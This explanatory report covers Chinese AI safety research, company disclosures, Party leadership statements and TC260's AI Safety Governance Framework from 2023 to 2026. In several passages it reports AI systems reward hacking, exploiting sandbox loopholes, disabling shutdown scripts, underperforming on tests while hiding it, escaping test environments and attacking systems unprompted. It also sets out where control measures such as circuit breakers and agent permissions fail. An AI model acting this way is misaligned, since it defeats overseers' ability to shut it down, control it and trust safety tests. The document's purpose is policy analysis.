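### What Chinese researchers publish

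Concern is harder to measure than safety research. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months, and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial share of them. The papers' subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power seeking.

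Output then grew quickly. ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (roughly, "China Goes Beyond Words: AI Safety Papers Surge, Research Groups Triple") cites Concordia AI's next report, which covers May 2024 to June 2025 and shows a rise from 11 papers a month to 26 within a year. The lower starting point suggests that Concordia AI changed how it counts papers, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable. Chinese researchers had also taken up previously marginal subjects, such as aligning systems more capable than people, detecting deception, and working out what goes on inside a model.

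In late 2025, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published PACEbench, a test of hacking ability in realistic networks with several machines and working defences. The seven leading models tested could exploit some simple, isolated flaws but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past real defences such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion was outdated by April 2026, when the London signatories described much stronger hacking abilities, but the test is still useful.

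A count of papers shows neither their quality nor their share of all Chinese AI research. It may also understate how many people would like to do this work. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, published by ChinaTalk, argues that the field mainly lacks money and jobs. Independent safety organisations in China have almost no funding, while the article estimates that Western philanthropists give 250 to 600 million dollars a year to AI safety. Most Chinese graduates who care about the subject can pursue it only as a hobby. State-backed bodies do much of the work, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory alone accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database.

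This makes the field's small size weaker evidence that researchers are unconcerned. The small size does suggest that the state doesn't consider this research urgent, since it could pay for more of it.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework meant to make Zhou's 45-degree idea usable. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, developers set a red line marking an intolerable level and a yellow line giving early warning.

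Suppose a developer sets the yellow line for cyberattacks at breaking into one test machine without help, and the red line at taking over a defended company network. A model that can do neither is in the green zone, and the developer may release it and keep monitoring it. A model that breaks into the test machine needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it takes over the network, the developer has to suspend its development, its release or both.

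The laboratory tested recent models against the framework in 2025 and found all of them in the green and yellow zones. In 2026, its researchers found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated fields when just 1 to 5 per cent of the data was false or harmful. They also studied how agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools.

The framework is more specific than the IDAIS statements about what a developer should do when a model becomes more dangerous, but it is not binding. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could apply it to its own models, while a company that crosses a red line decides for itself whether to stop.

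### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models from Chinese and foreign companies and calculates a Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index reflects a model's safeguards as well as its dangerous abilities, so the highly capable GPT and Claude models can have consistently low scores. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the first round of results, reports that the highest score rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

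These figures are cumulative maximums, so each shows the riskiest model released up to that time and can never go down. If one developer releases a badly protected model and twenty others improve their safeguards, the figure still rises. Scores for individual model families from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax peaked early in some fields and then fell. A 50 per cent rise in an index also does not mean that people are 50 per cent more likely to lose control of AI.

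The results for 2026 are less reassuring. For the first quarter, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Comparisons between the two versions mix changes in the models with changes in the tests. The split between misuse and loss of control is still plausible, because a company can train a model to refuse questions about weapons much more easily than it can check what an agent will do unsupervised.

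### What the companies promised and what they disclosed

In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI joined foreign companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish how they would stay below them, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the resulting policies usually contain, including internal and external oversight and a procedure for regular updates.

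That December, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 14 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up dedicated safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, and protect data. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States, but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do. The pledge's text is consistent with both views, since a company could keep all these promises while testing its models only for banned political content. DeepSeek did not sign one round of the pledges, but its absence is hard to interpret because the signatories have disclosed so little.

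ZDNet Korea reports that by mid-2025, nine of the 13 leading developers that Concordia AI examined had published technical reports, and three of those had included specific safety results. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, or on loss of control. That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Zhipu, by then known abroad as Z.ai, had shared more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers still found that companies in general said too little about key risks.

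The research firm SemiAnalysis later made a much larger count, covering 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine models had results available by the day of release. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis counted any result tied to a named model, including tests for toxic language and privacy. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results that covered cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

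The practice is probably better than the percentage suggests. Many of the 857 releases may be small or minor versions that need no separate report, the companies may have run tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The finding about frontier models is harder to discount. Z.ai was one of the nine companies. The Seoul text did not require a public result for every model, but outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai respects its thresholds unless it publishes its results.

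Some of the missing information may reach the government. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that one of its models had found, then removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

Chinese engineers have nevertheless become frank about one cause of loss of control. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June 2026 that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". The team trains leading models, and its claim is close to the first step of the argument that Bengio, Yao and their co-authors made in 2023. In a DeepSeek paper, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors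 warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

Colville found that Chinese companies' papers describe agents that exploited network access left open in their test environments, and some that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident in someone else's systems. An outside company, Frontier Security, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had used a loophole in its sandbox (a closed test environment) during cybersecurity tests. The companies' engineers treat reward hacking as a defect that makes agents unreliable. They would have to deal with it even if they thought talk of extinction was absurd, so these findings don't show that they expect a catastrophe.

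In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a separate department for alignment and preparedness. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* (roughly, "ByteDance Sets Up AI Safety and Alignment Department to Guard Against Agent Risks"), the department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed. The department's work includes agent safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese media called it the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory, since other companies had mostly left this work to general compliance staff.

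ByteDance formed part of the department by moving in its existing responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff. But it also began to recruit ten researchers in China and California and promised the department computing power comparable to that of the teams that build its frontier models, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. It plans to have outside institutions check its work. Staff at Seed reportedly think safety will decide whether companies can use models on a large scale at all. That motive gives ByteDance good reason to make its agents reliable for customers, but a weaker reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that might never affect its sales.

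## What the Party leadership has said, 2023–2026

Since 2023, Xi Jinping and other Party leaders have called for human control of AI, early warning and restraint between countries, usually in a sentence or two of a text about something else. In his 2026 keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi told his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Analysts knew of no earlier speech in which he had applied that phrase to AI in particular.

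### The 2023 initiative and the Bletchley signature

Chinese diplomats used strong language about controlling AI before Xi did. At the Security Council meeting in July 2023 where Zeng Yi warned of extinction, Ambassador Zhang Jun asked for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to them. He said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo in which MIRI, an American AI safety organisation, collected statements to show that China wants to cooperate.

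In October 2023 Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles addressed to all countries. The foreign ministry's Chinese text opens by warning of risks that are hard to foresee and stating that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity. After a principle on human welfare come principles on sovereignty, which say that suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they serve and oppose using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere with another country's social system. The Initiative addresses misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals only after these, and also asks the major powers to be careful with military AI.

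Sheehan points out that the initiative's clause on human control echoes the science ministry's 2021 norms, and he regards its inclusion as the top leadership's endorsement of the principle. A committee of scholars under Xue Lan wrote the norms, so this is the clearest case of expert wording reaching Xi. But the committee had used the phrase mainly about ordinary products, and Xi's initiative did not make it more precise or place any obligation on companies. China still treats the initiative as a statement of its position. In November 2025 the government submitted it to a UN panel on science and technology as its contribution to a discussion of AI.

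Two weeks after the initiative, China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI. The declaration imposed no new requirements, so China gave up little by signing. Signing also kept China in a process that its officials feared being excluded from.

The rank of the Chinese delegates suggests that fear of frontier risks was not China's main motive at the AI summits. China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley, but in February 2025 it sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, to the Paris AI summit as Xi's special representative. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the Paris statement mainly promoted AI development, and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols. If concern about extreme risks had determined the rank, the more senior official should have gone to Bletchley. China may have had other reasons for sending Zhang, such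 as relations with France.

Between the two summits, in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI. The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing drew up their five red lines two months later, so he cannot have taken the idea from their statement. The Ditchley statement had used the expression in October 2023, but it is common in diplomacy, so the shared wording is weak evidence that he took it from there.

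### The Third Plenum sentence

The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024. The resulting decision is the kind of blueprint for economic and social policy that the Party issues about every five years. One of its clauses is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish an artificial intelligence safety/security supervision and regulation system".

In the official English translation, the Party is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official version is softer, because "oversight" can mean just watching, while the Chinese word *jianguan* (监管) also covers regulation. But the official translators chose "safety" for *anquan*, which some earlier documents translated as "security".

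A third translation shows how hard that choice is. CSIS Interpret: China, a translation project at a Washington think tank, translated the Party's own study guide to the decision, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. The translation renders the same Chinese words as "AI safety" in the heading of the relevant question and "AI security" in the sentence below it.

The clause's position in the decision is more informative than any of the translations. It is in the national security section, in a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers emergency response and disaster relief. It follows items on food and drug safety and on biosafety monitoring and early warning, and comes directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He is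 confident that they did not mean political content, because the decision covers generative AI content in a separate section.

His argument is strong on that last point but weaker on which threats the leaders had in mind. Much food regulation deals with frequent, limited harms, so a faulty medical program or a badly designed self-driving lorry would fit beside it just as well as an AI system that nobody can switch off. Biosafety is a closer parallel to catastrophic risk, since a single escaped pathogen could kill people in many countries.

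#### What the Party said it meant

The study guide is the nearest thing to an official answer. Two publishers compiled it, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Question 97 is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, and the guide gives three reasons.

The compilers began with the speed of progress. They wrote that "general AI", their term for large models and generative AI, had made a breakthrough and might change the structure of employment, challenge law and ethics, invade privacy and upset the norms of international relations. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. Their Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also the usual term for AGI, but they were evidently using it for chatbots that already existed. A search for official mentions of AGI would therefore pick up this passage, although it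 has nothing to do with machines that surpass people.

The next reason was higher-quality economic growth. The compilers wanted China to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later", assess the "unpredictable security risks" of a disruptive technology, and give up growth achieved at the expense of safety. Their alternative was to develop and govern at the same time. This argument for precaution could support early work on loss of control, but it could equally support early work on job losses, which the compilers had actually named.

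Their last reason was China's role in the world. They cited American safety standards, European regulation and the British summit as evidence that other countries took the subject seriously. They also opposed the American restrictions on technology exports known as "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙). The British summit therefore did have some effect in China after the signing, because Party publishers could cite it to justify regulation at home.

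A later opinion article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, was much closer to what scientists like Andrew Yao were saying. Sheehan reports that it stressed the safety risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

The study guide tells officials how to understand the decision, so it is better evidence of what the Party wanted them to believe. The opinion article has less authority, but it shows that the technical concern could be published in the Party's main newspaper within weeks of the plenum. Neither text proves that the leaders who approved the clause were thinking of a machine that escapes control.

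Zhang and Li (2025), both at the industrial economics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, saw a more commercial purpose in the clause. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, they called the new system a necessary response to AI's risks, but also a first step toward removing institutional constraints and releasing new sources of growth. Their view fits the study guide's second reason well.

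#### Where the clause came from and what it led to

No published source connects the clause to a particular scientist. The IDAIS scientists could have had some influence, since they presented their red lines to officials in Beijing four months before the plenum. Yao and Zhou Bowen called for research to shift towards safety at the World AI Conference in July 2024, but that was only about two weeks before the plenum, probably too late to affect the clause. The study guide credits Xi's earlier statements and cites foreign governments, but its passage on AI names no Chinese expert.

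The leadership's influence on experts is easier to document than the reverse. At the Beijing Institute of Technology, the Party office for teachers made the plenum its study theme for August 2024 and reprinted the whole decision. In December, the head of an office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. It predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum had included it. Its recommendations covered misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The essay counted falling behind other countries among the risks of AI but did not discuss loss of control.

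AI Safety in China describes another essay from February 2025, in which Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued that China must put the existential risks of AI on its national security agenda. This suggests he did not think the plenum had already done so.

The clause directed the ministries to act, and TC260 published the first version of its risk framework two months later. But the clause set no deadline, named no responsible body and placed no duty on developers. In March 2025 the premier's Government Work Report, which sets priorities for the year, mentioned large models and robots but not AI safety. The state planning agency's annual report did refer to safety and ethics in AI research and applications, for the first time.

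### Ding's "gray rhino" and the emergency plans

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, who heads the Party's science and technology commission and belongs to the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025. He warned that reckless competition between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a term for a very likely but neglected danger. He promised that China would not take part in such competition.

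Concordia AI considered the term "gray rhino" significant because senior officials rarely apply it to a specific risk, and when they applied it to finance, government action tended to accompany it. The comparison with finance is limited, because Chinese regulators can give orders to Chinese banks, but the danger Ding described was a race between states, which China cannot stop alone. A country that is behind in a race and subject to export controls also has a reason to ask for restraint, whether or not it fears the technology.

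Ding also compared safety measures to a car's brakes, saying that a driver without working brakes cannot "step on the accelerator with confidence". The comparison works for a product whose faults engineers can find and repair as they go, but it is less helpful for the danger Liu and colleagues described in 2021, in which safety measures may fail because the system has become more capable.

Ding praised the UN's record on nuclear and biological governance and wanted it to have a similar role for AI. This suggests that he had large dangers in mind, though he named neither loss of control nor any weapon as the harm to expect. He also said that AI must not become a "game for the rich". He announced no new rule, and neither Concordia AI nor MIRI links the speech to a particular adviser.

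Officials soon included AI in domestic plans. On 25 February 2025 the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It lists AI safety among the risks that authorities should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on "constructing a safer China". Xi treated AI there as a matter of public security, like disaster prevention, workplace safety, and food and drug safety. He wanted governments to act early to prevent such dangers.

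The emergency plan comes closer to imposing a duty than any earlier leadership statement because it includes an instruction for authorities to keep watch, though accounts of the plan do not specify what they should watch for. If an AI agent began copying itself from one company's servers to another's, an emergency official would learn of it only from the companies' reports, and would need to know in advance that such reports mattered. The plan's list is also broad enough to cover much smaller problems, such as a failure in traffic-light software.

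### Zheng Nanning at the Politburo

The Politburo's study session on 25 April 2025 was its first on AI since Gao Wen's lecture in 2018. Xinhua, the official news agency, reported that Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured and offered proposals for the leaders' work, and that the leaders then held a discussion before Xi spoke.

Most of Xi's reported speech was about catching up. He wanted breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, a greater role for companies in research, and hardware and software that were "independent and controllable". "Controllable" again referred to China's control over its supply of technology.

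In the passage on risk, Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". The newsletter AI Safety in China identified this as the first official use of that phrase about AI. Xi called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and on systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The newsletter considered this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level text.

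It specified what to build in more detail than the plenum's clause did, but was no clearer about the danger. The official account does not mention generative AI, AGI or any other type of system. The government could build all three mechanisms just to deal with data leaks and deepfakes.

Zheng's lecture is the best-documented contact between an AI scientist and the top leadership in these years. He ran his university from 2003 to 2014, belonged to the Chinese Academy of Engineering and had been a delegate to three Party congresses. He researched computer vision and computer architecture, and had rarely spoken publicly about large models.

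Three months later Zheng gave a speech at the 2025 World AI Conference that included one slide on safety and governance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that he said AI was already showing some ability to improve itself, and that once it took charge of its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Gao and his co-authors had published the same argument from recursive self-improvement in 2021. Zheng added that companies and countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight of it.

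Zheng may well have raised frontier safety with the Politburo in April, but his proposals to the leaders remain unpublished, and he had not discussed the subject in public before the session. He may also have become interested in it while preparing the lecture, or felt freer to discuss it after Xi had spoken of unprecedented risks.

The wording of Xi's request could also have arisen without Zheng's influence. At the UN in 2023, Zhang Jun had asked for warning and response mechanisms, and the plenum's decision referred to biosafety monitoring and early warning. Once officials had classified AI as a public security matter, they could apply that field's usual vocabulary to it.

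In July 2025, just before the conference, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Shanghai Party secretary and a Politburo member, together with Yao and others. It appears to have been Hinton's first visit to China. At the conference he told a vice-minister of science and technology that AI "must remain under human control". The vice-minister replied that China attached great importance to both development and safety. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably discussed loss of control, as he did in his public speeches, although the official accounts of the meetings do not specify the risks. Xi used the phrase a year later.

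### The five-year plan and Xi's Shanghai speech

As usual, the Party Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, became study material for Party members. At the Beijing Institute of Technology, one Party committee's reading for December 2025 included both the recommendations and a report on a Politburo session about keeping the internet clean. The Politburo held that session within months of its session on AI, and political control of content remained as important as before.

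In his Shanghai speech on 17 July 2026, Xi presented the new plan mainly as a source of "immense opportunities". He spoke of the "AI Plus" programme for using AI throughout the economy and of core industries worth more than a trillion yuan. He said that China also attached great importance to safety and was improving its laws, policies, application rules and ethical principles. This list closely matches the one from the April 2025 session. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. He did not mention any duty under the plan concerning catastrophic risk.

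Xi also used the speech to call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the Chinese text, the quoted phrase has the same sixteen characters as the clause in the 2021 norms. Xi was using wording from an expert committee's non-binding text, which most likely reached the speech through the 2023 initiative. In the next sentence of the speech, he objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others.

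The passage on loss of control comes near the end. In the Chinese version, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more precisely they must judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The English version weakens this link between the pace of progress and the need for control by listing several things that "we must" do while AI advances at great speed. The idea somewhat resembles Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line, but it is simple enough that Xi's speechwriters could have come up with it themselves.

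Xi did not explain who might lose control of what. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that the word probably referred to AI systems going wrong. She noted that Xi had already warned of loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks might also reflect a concern about flaws in the models themselves.

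She still saw no clear sign that the leaders worried about alignment the way foreign researchers do. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal had published an essay that took a wider view of human control, one that included preserving people's own judgement and power. In that sense, a doctor who always accepts a program's diagnosis has lost some control, even if the hospital can switch the program off.

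All of Xi's numerical promises were about access to AI. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up application centres with six regional groups and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. He offered no comparable sum, staff or deadline for preventing loss of control. Foreign news reports also emphasised the diplomacy. Fortune (2026) began with his call for a global effort and his objection to "overstretching" national security, and DW began with his call for cooperation and his view that no single country should dominate the industry.

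### Shared concern or general phrases?

MIRI reads the speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". Its quotation leaves out the middle of Xi's sentence, where he called for AI that benefits humanity and for precise and effective governance. The omission makes loss of control look like the main subject of a speech that was mostly about development and international cooperation, though it does not reverse his meaning.

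The opposite reading, that such phrases are diplomacy, fits the texts written for foreigners well. China wants influence over international rules and wants developing countries to adopt its technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group made a more specific version of this argument in the DigiChina forum. When Chinese models lagged, she wrote, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. As the models approached the frontier, China gained a reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". But the models' progress also gives Chinese leaders more reason to worry, because the most capable systems are increasingly Chinese.

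The plenum's decision, the emergency plan and the Politburo sessions were all meant to direct work inside China, so diplomacy cannot explain them. Until 2026, though, the leaders' domestic texts called in vaguer terms for AI safety, monitoring and early warning, while the plainest statements about human control came at Davos or in documents addressed to other governments. The Politburo session of January 2026 is important because Xi, though speaking about new technologies as a whole, raised loss of control with the Party's own leaders six months before he did so in front of foreign guests.

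Fear of AI may also lead the leadership to want more AI development. Sheehan notes that policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A large cyberattack using such a model would be serious misuse, and possibly catastrophic, but officials who expect one from a rival will see stronger Chinese models as part of the defence.

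Together, the texts support a moderate version of the first reading. By July 2024 the leadership was treating AI as a possible danger to public safety, and by 2026 Xi thought the government should prepare to prevent loss of control. In these published texts, no leader mentioned superintelligence or human extinction, or suggested that China should slow down.

Regulators had already gone into more detail than Xi. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks and called on developers to improve at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Since the guidelines came two months before the Shanghai speech, Xi may have been endorsing work already under way. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.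 In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

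## The cyberspace regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026

On 9 September 2024, less than two months after the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety/security, TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, both during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. Each version contains principles, a catalogue of risks, measures against them, and advice for developers and users. The first version says that it implements Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the plenum.

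Most of the catalogue covers ordinary problems such as biased training data, leaked personal information and banned content. The passages on catastrophic risk are short, but they changed substantially in two years. The table includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, because Chinese developers release many of them.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
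|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first | Some models have already resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broken out of tests |
| Weapons and cyberattack | AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and could find and exploit software flaws | Terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI systems | Attackers could order complex cyberattacks in plain language, and agents might start attacks unprompted |
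| Open-weight models | Flaws spread to products built on a model | Criminals could train "malicious models" more easily | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Risk grading | A proposal, without levels | Five levels, from three factors | Five levels, with detailed rules for each industry to follow |
| Countermeasures | Filter weapons data, trace end use, register powerful systems | Circuit breakers, "one-click control", final decisions by people | Identities and minimal permissions for agents, human approval of risky acts |

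### From a distant scenario to reported behaviour

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The official English translation describes the risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from people. The Chinese text is more cautious. According to The Straits Times, the drafters wrote that such a future could not be ruled out.

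A chart at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk to technical countermeasures. For loss of control, it lists only one, which is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". A power company could use such measures to shut down a faulty program, but they would do little against a model that had copied itself to a rented server, because the server might be outside these fields.

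The drafters proposed more safeguards against misuse. They warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They called on developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data, remove functions that people might abuse, and trace what customers used a system for. These steps suit a company that runs its own model better than one that releases it for download, because the company can't trace how people use downloaded copies.

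Version 2.0 described a more sudden loss of control. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 drafters thought AI might make an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. A regulator facing such a leap could not rely on warning signs in weaker systems before acting. The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected it to threats to human survival and to a scenario of "AI breaking loose". According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the passages on extreme risk among the most important changes. He wrote that they had brought existential risks into policy.

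The 2025 version covers open models less thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer call its passage on these models the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but find the proposed remedy unsatisfying. The remedy is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to the next, which would not stop criminals from retraining a sound model for harmful purposes.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes part of the danger as already present, saying that AI has shown a "self-accelerating" (自加速) trend in which models improve themselves recursively. It says people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. This was the central worry of the 2021 paper on strong AI, and it now appears in a document issued under a regulator's guidance. The preface gives no evidence for the trend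 and no estimate of its speed.

A less noticeable change, which may matter more in practice, is that the new catalogue lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the inherent defects of models, alongside hallucination. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass its safeguards, deceive testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Chinese sceptics had dismissed loss of control since 2016 on the ground that machines have no inner life. That objection does not apply to these behaviours, which engineers can look for in log files and which do not require a machine to be conscious or to want power for its own sake.

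A box in the same chapter gives three examples, which the drafters attribute to industry reports without naming any model or company:

- Some models, on receiving an order to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Others recognised that they were in a test, deliberately did worse, and hid what they had done in order to get a more favourable evaluation.
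- To raise their test scores, models exploited flaws in a test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

The drafters concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. Their first example also shows a weakness in version 2.0's remedy, a circuit breaker, which only works if the AI system cannot reach it. A shutdown script on the same machine as the model does not meet that condition. The self-destruct device that Zhao Tingyang proposed in 2018 had the same flaw.

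The section on cyberattacks also describes how an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system because the attack would help it finish. In a severe case, the drafters wrote, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning. They treated both open and closed models as risky. People can strip the safeguards from an open model, while the maker of a closed one designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. The criticism of closed models is fair, and it also suits a country whose companies compete with closed American models by giving theirs away.

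The opening principles call for active study of "consensus criteria" (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The same sentence makes promoting innovation the "first priority". Version 1.0 had no similar call for study. "Consensus criteria" could mean an international agreement on which abilities should delay a model's release, or merely shared definitions. The passage doesn't specify which, or who should do the work.

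### The appendix on agents

An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine of the 48 pages of Chinese text in version 3.0. The South Korean news site OhmyNews summarises the appendix's main requirements and compares them to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its work requires. A person has to approve high-risk operations. When an agent's work ends, the operator withdraws its credentials and stops any processes still running.

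An agent that books travel for a company, for example, could read staff calendars but not the payroll, and would need a manager's approval to buy an expensive ticket. If it tried to read salaries, the system would block it and record which agent had tried. When the company retired the agent, it would revoke the agent's passwords so that nobody could reactivate it a year later to get into the booking system.

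These controls help against mistakes, hijacked agents and some early forms of loss of control. They work less well once an agent has someone else's credentials or has copied itself to a machine the operator does not know about, because the operator can retire only the agents on its own list. Human approval also depends on the agent requesting it.

The agent section of the catalogue probably draws heavily on TC260's technical work. A few months earlier, in a 90-page report described by AI Safety in China, the committee had sorted 11 threats to agents by four abilities: perception, planning, memory and action. Version 3.0 groups the risks under identity and permissions, planning, the use of tools, and memory, and three of these four headings closely match the report's. The report was mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, so this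 part of version 3.0 would make sense to engineers who had never worried about superintelligence.

Risk grading is harder to apply to advanced agents. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that graders should consider where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, then place the risk on one of five levels from "low" to "extremely serious". Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors. An experimental agent in a laboratory might make an unexpected leap in capability, but it has no customers or field of application yet, so two of the three factors would suggest a low grade.

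The framework expresses official concern about loss of control alongside other concerns. OhmyNews points out that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. It considers the most notable clause in the new version to be the one that treats foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk, but version 1.0 had already classified them that way.

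### Who wrote it, and for whom

The contents page of version 1.0 lists no acknowledgements, but Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the work and gathered comments from across the AI community. According to the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency team organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found China's most influential government-linked technical organisations in the acknowledgements, along with leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei.

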